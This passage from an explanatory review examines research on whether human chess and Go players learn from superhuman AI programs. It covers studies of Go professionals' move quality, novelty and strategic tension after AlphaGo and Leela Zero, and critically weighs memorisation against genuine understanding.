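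Lomasov and colleagues then tested vectors from ordinary chess on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Accuracy for knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, fell from 84% to 72%. So a vector may partly respond to familiar arrangements of pieces, not only to the intended idea. If AlphaZero's new concepts have the same problem, some puzzles in a set may share a typical arrangement more than a plan, which would make it harder for a grandmaster to learn anything general from them.

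The closest work with weaker players is Cui and colleagues' experiment with university students, who had explanations of the solutions in front of them. The researchers divided 25 of the students by their online chess ratings. When the opponent chose the reply that each student handled worst, the average scores were:

| Rating | No text | Children's chess book | o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
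| 801 to 1300 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
| 1301 to 2000 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |

All three groups scored higher with either text. But even the strongest students were far below grandmaster level, and the book taught standard tactics, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary players could learn AlphaZero's less familiar ideas or would need a different kind of lesson.

Outside experiments, many chess players already study with engines, and nobody selects the examples for them. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players on an online platform played less diverse openings as they gained experience with AI analysis. Players can evidently pick up habits from an engine without a researcher first isolating a concept, as professional Go players did after AlphaGo.

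## Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. Within two years, anyone could download a program stronger than any professional. Researchers can compare players' official games from before and after AlphaGo, although nobody chose examples for the players or set them tests. Players may not use programs during these games, so any improvement is in their unaided play.

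### Better moves after decades of little change

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They compared every move with the one that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, would have played in the same position:

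decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 50%, the player's move scores 98%. Average scores changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also found the first move in each game at which the sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a novelty score, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50. Novelty normally falls over time, because as the records grow, it takes more moves for a game to differ from all of them, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017.

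The table gives average decision quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI:

| Type of move | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move that first departs from earlier games | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good. But this does little to support the claim in the paper's title that AI improved decisions by increasing novelty. Each game has only one such move, so its extra gain of about 0.5 points adds less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves. A new move might lead to positions that players handle better, but the analysis doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

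### AlphaGo's games or a program to practise with

Until 2017, professionals could study AlphaGo's published games but couldn't use it to analyze a position. Leela, whose February 2017 update used a method similar to AlphaGo's, was the first public program to surpass the best players. The open-source Leela Zero followed in October. For any position, it shows several possible moves, the chance of winning after each one, and how the game would probably continue.

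Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this sequence of events to investigate what players had learned from. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020 and measured how far each move fell short of Leela Zero's choice. The average shortfall was 3.52 percentage points. It barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, then dropped markedly once Leela Zero was available. The improvement was limited to each player's first 50 moves.

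South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and the researchers used players in service as a comparison group, assuming they couldn't use the programs. These players showed no clear improvement after Leela Zero's release, while players with access did. But military service also limited players to about one tournament a month and kept them away from colleagues who were picking up the new moves, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of the programs from the effect of playing against people who used them.

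Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, analysed 749,190 moves by professionals from several countries, all from the first 30 moves of games played between 2015 and 2019. Before Leela's February 2017 update, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. Afterwards, this loss was 0.76 points (30.5%) smaller, which adds up to about 11 points over a player's 15 moves. The number of serious errors, which lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 points each, fell by about a third.

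Choi and colleagues also found little change in the 11 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela's update, which supports the earlier result. Improvement after the update was gradual. In their trend model, the gain was only 0.22 points in the first full quarter and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter after that. This slow start may be why Shin, Kim and Kim saw so little change before October 2017, even though Leela was available for the last eight months of their AlphaGo period.

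Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the AI's "reasoning processes", not from its actions alone. There is fairly good evidence that having a program at home helped players more than AlphaGo's games did, but the two differ in more than the reasoning they show. A public collection has only 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, while a player with Leela Zero can analyse as many positions as they like, including those from their own games. Leela Zero also doesn't give its reasons in words.

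Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in interviews quoted by Choi and colleagues that players used to replay a game together and discuss which move had been the mistake. Now the program shows them the mistake directly, for example when a move lowers a player's chance of winning from 60% to 40%. This gives players corrective feedback on their own decisions, which AlphaGo's published games could not provide. A discussion on the website of the writer Henrik Karlsson offers another explanation, that players gain from seeing a huge amount of concrete play and pay little attention to the reasoning. The game records are consistent with both explanations.

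Having a computer to play against doesn't seem to be enough to improve professionals' play. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than the professionals. They contrast this with a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of early chess computers, which reached players in Western Europe from 1977 and Soviet players from 1989. Those computers were also weaker than the best players, and mainly helped less skilled players who had few opportunities to train. The later, stronger Go programs helped professionals at every level, though weaker professionals gained somewhat more.

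### Copied openings and new positions

Some of the improvement certainly involves copying. Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned by playing itself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that it rediscovered the human joseki during 40 days of training, then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals studied the new sequences, which have since become the norm in top competitions.

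A player who copies a joseki without knowing why it works would still score well on decision quality. Understanding should also help in positions the player has never studied. Several results from Choi and colleagues suggest copying. They compared players under 27 with older ones, expecting the younger group to use the programs more. The share of moves that matched the program's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among the younger players, while the share among its top five choices rose by only 1.8 points more. The younger players had apparently learned the program's first choices in particular, although there may also have been less room for improvement on the broader measure.

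The younger players' advantage also faded quickly over the course of a game. They improved by an average of 0.203 points per move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 over the first 180. If every game lasted 180 moves, the extra gain on moves 31 to 180 would be about 0.02 points per move, and the first 30 moves would account for roughly two thirds of the total. Choi and colleagues suggest that players have more to learn in the opening because it is so uncertain. But openings also repeat more often than any other part of the game, which makes them the easiest part to memorise.

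Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether memory could explain their results. Each time, the improvement or the rise in novelty remained:

| What they examined | What happened after 2016–2017 | How memory could still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice | Quality rose | A player may remember another program's choice, or a second-best move |
| Moves 21 to 50 | Quality rose | Familiar corner patterns appear on boards that are new as a whole |
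| Replies to a move KataGo would not have played | Quality rose | Players can also study replies to common mistakes |
| New moves that differed from KataGo's choice | They came earlier in the game | A player may remember another program's choice |
| New moves, after adding 600,000 moves from AI games to the records | They still came earlier | Players may have studied other AI games |

The test with later moves is the most convincing. By move 21, 99% of games differ from every recorded game, so players can't be replaying a whole game from memory. In the 2021 study, Korean professionals improved over their first 50 moves each, or about the first 100 moves of the game. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, and the evidence supports that. A player who knows a corner pattern still has to judge whether it suits the rest of the board.

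Even so, players can find better moves in new positions without understanding the game better. A player who has memorized the opening saves time on the clock and can think longer about later moves. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters unfamiliar positions to solve under equal conditions, but nobody tested these professionals that way.

The rise in novelty is weak evidence of understanding, because players can produce many new games by combining a few copied patterns. If players choose from only five patterns in each of the four corners, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, even before counting the different orders in which they might make the moves. This could also reconcile the rise in novelty with the loss of diversity found in other research. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI reduced diversity in professional games between 2003 and 2021. Individual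 games may diverge from previously recorded games sooner while the profession as a whole uses fewer patterns.

### More unsettled areas at once

Measures of move quality don't show whether the character of the game has changed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures strategic tension, which is how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. When tension is low, players can settle one fight without worrying about the rest of the board, but when it is high, one move may affect several groups of stones and unsettled areas.

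To calculate the tension in a position, KataGo first predicts who will own each point on the board. The researchers' program then adds a stone at a random empty point and checks how the predictions change. It repeats this with several random stones and gives every pair of groups, and every pair of a group and an unsettled area, a link with the strength

w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δᵢ × Δⱼ| × √(Eᵢ × Eⱼ) / 19

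Here Δ is the change in an area's predicted ownership, d is the distance between the two areas, and L is a typical range that shrinks as the board fills. E depends on the size of an unsettled area, or on how many empty points a group touches. If a stone changes the ownership of two areas by 0.4 and 0.5, the product of the two changes is 0.2, but if it affects only one of the areas, the product is zero.

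The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, and it grows when many areas are strongly connected. For example, if four areas form two separate pairs, each with a link of 0.5, the tension is 0.5, but it rises to 1.5 if all four areas are linked to each other at that strength. For each period, the researchers added up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

The analysis covered top professional tournaments from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension rose significantly over that time (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). Professionals after 2016 had consistently higher tension than those between 2000 and 2015, and came close to Leela Zero, whose tension was only slightly higher in the middle of the game.

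General improvement doesn't seem to explain the rise in tension, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups, which produces even more tension than random moves. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that modern professionals have learned a new style from AI, keeping distant parts of the board connected and delaying simplification of the position.

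The timing only partly fits this explanation. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. The researchers note that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about the time the rise began, but these were much weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no benefit from Crazy Stone even in 2015. Something else probably started the trend, and AlphaGo and its successors may have strengthened it.

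Professionals also did not adopt all of the engines' habits. In computer tournaments, engines play farther from the previous move and touch enemy stones less often than people do. Since 2016, professionals have played slightly closer to the previous move and touched enemy stones slightly more often. On a chart of move distance against captured stones, their position has moved closer to that of the engines, mainly because they capture more stones, which beginners also do.

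The paper's data also don't fully support its title. In games that are still close, modern professionals make almost no errors (moves that lose more than three points of territory) in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rises to between 5% and 10% in the middle of the game and nearly 15% towards the end. Overall, engines make errors on 2.1% of moves, compared with 4.4% for professionals. The researchers did not calculate these rates for professionals before 2016, so although their data show that players now get into more complex positions, they don't show that players handle such positions better than earlier players would have.

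### Who used the programs and what else changed

None of these researchers knew which players used a program, or how much, so Choi and colleagues used age and nationality as proxies for use. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had less exposure to the programs. Younger players improved more than older ones, although the two groups had followed similar trends before 2017. These patterns are consistent with players learning from AI, but young players also differ from older ones in how much they train and how readily they change their style.

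The older group is also an imperfect comparison, because many of its members used the programs too, and the rest met the new openings in their opponents' games. The difference between the groups is therefore probably smaller than the full effect of the programs. The before-and-after comparisons avoid that problem but include the effects of everything else that changed in the same years, such as tournament schedules or other training methods. Another cause is much more plausible for tension, which had been rising since 2008, than for move quality, which had changed little for decades until the programs arrived.

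The programs used to score the moves are also similar to the ones players studied, so a professional who copied a harmless quirk of Leela Zero would score better without playing any better. Results against other people are a useful check on this. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for other differences between players, Choi and colleagues estimated the increase at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves statistically accounted for only about a fifth of that increase.
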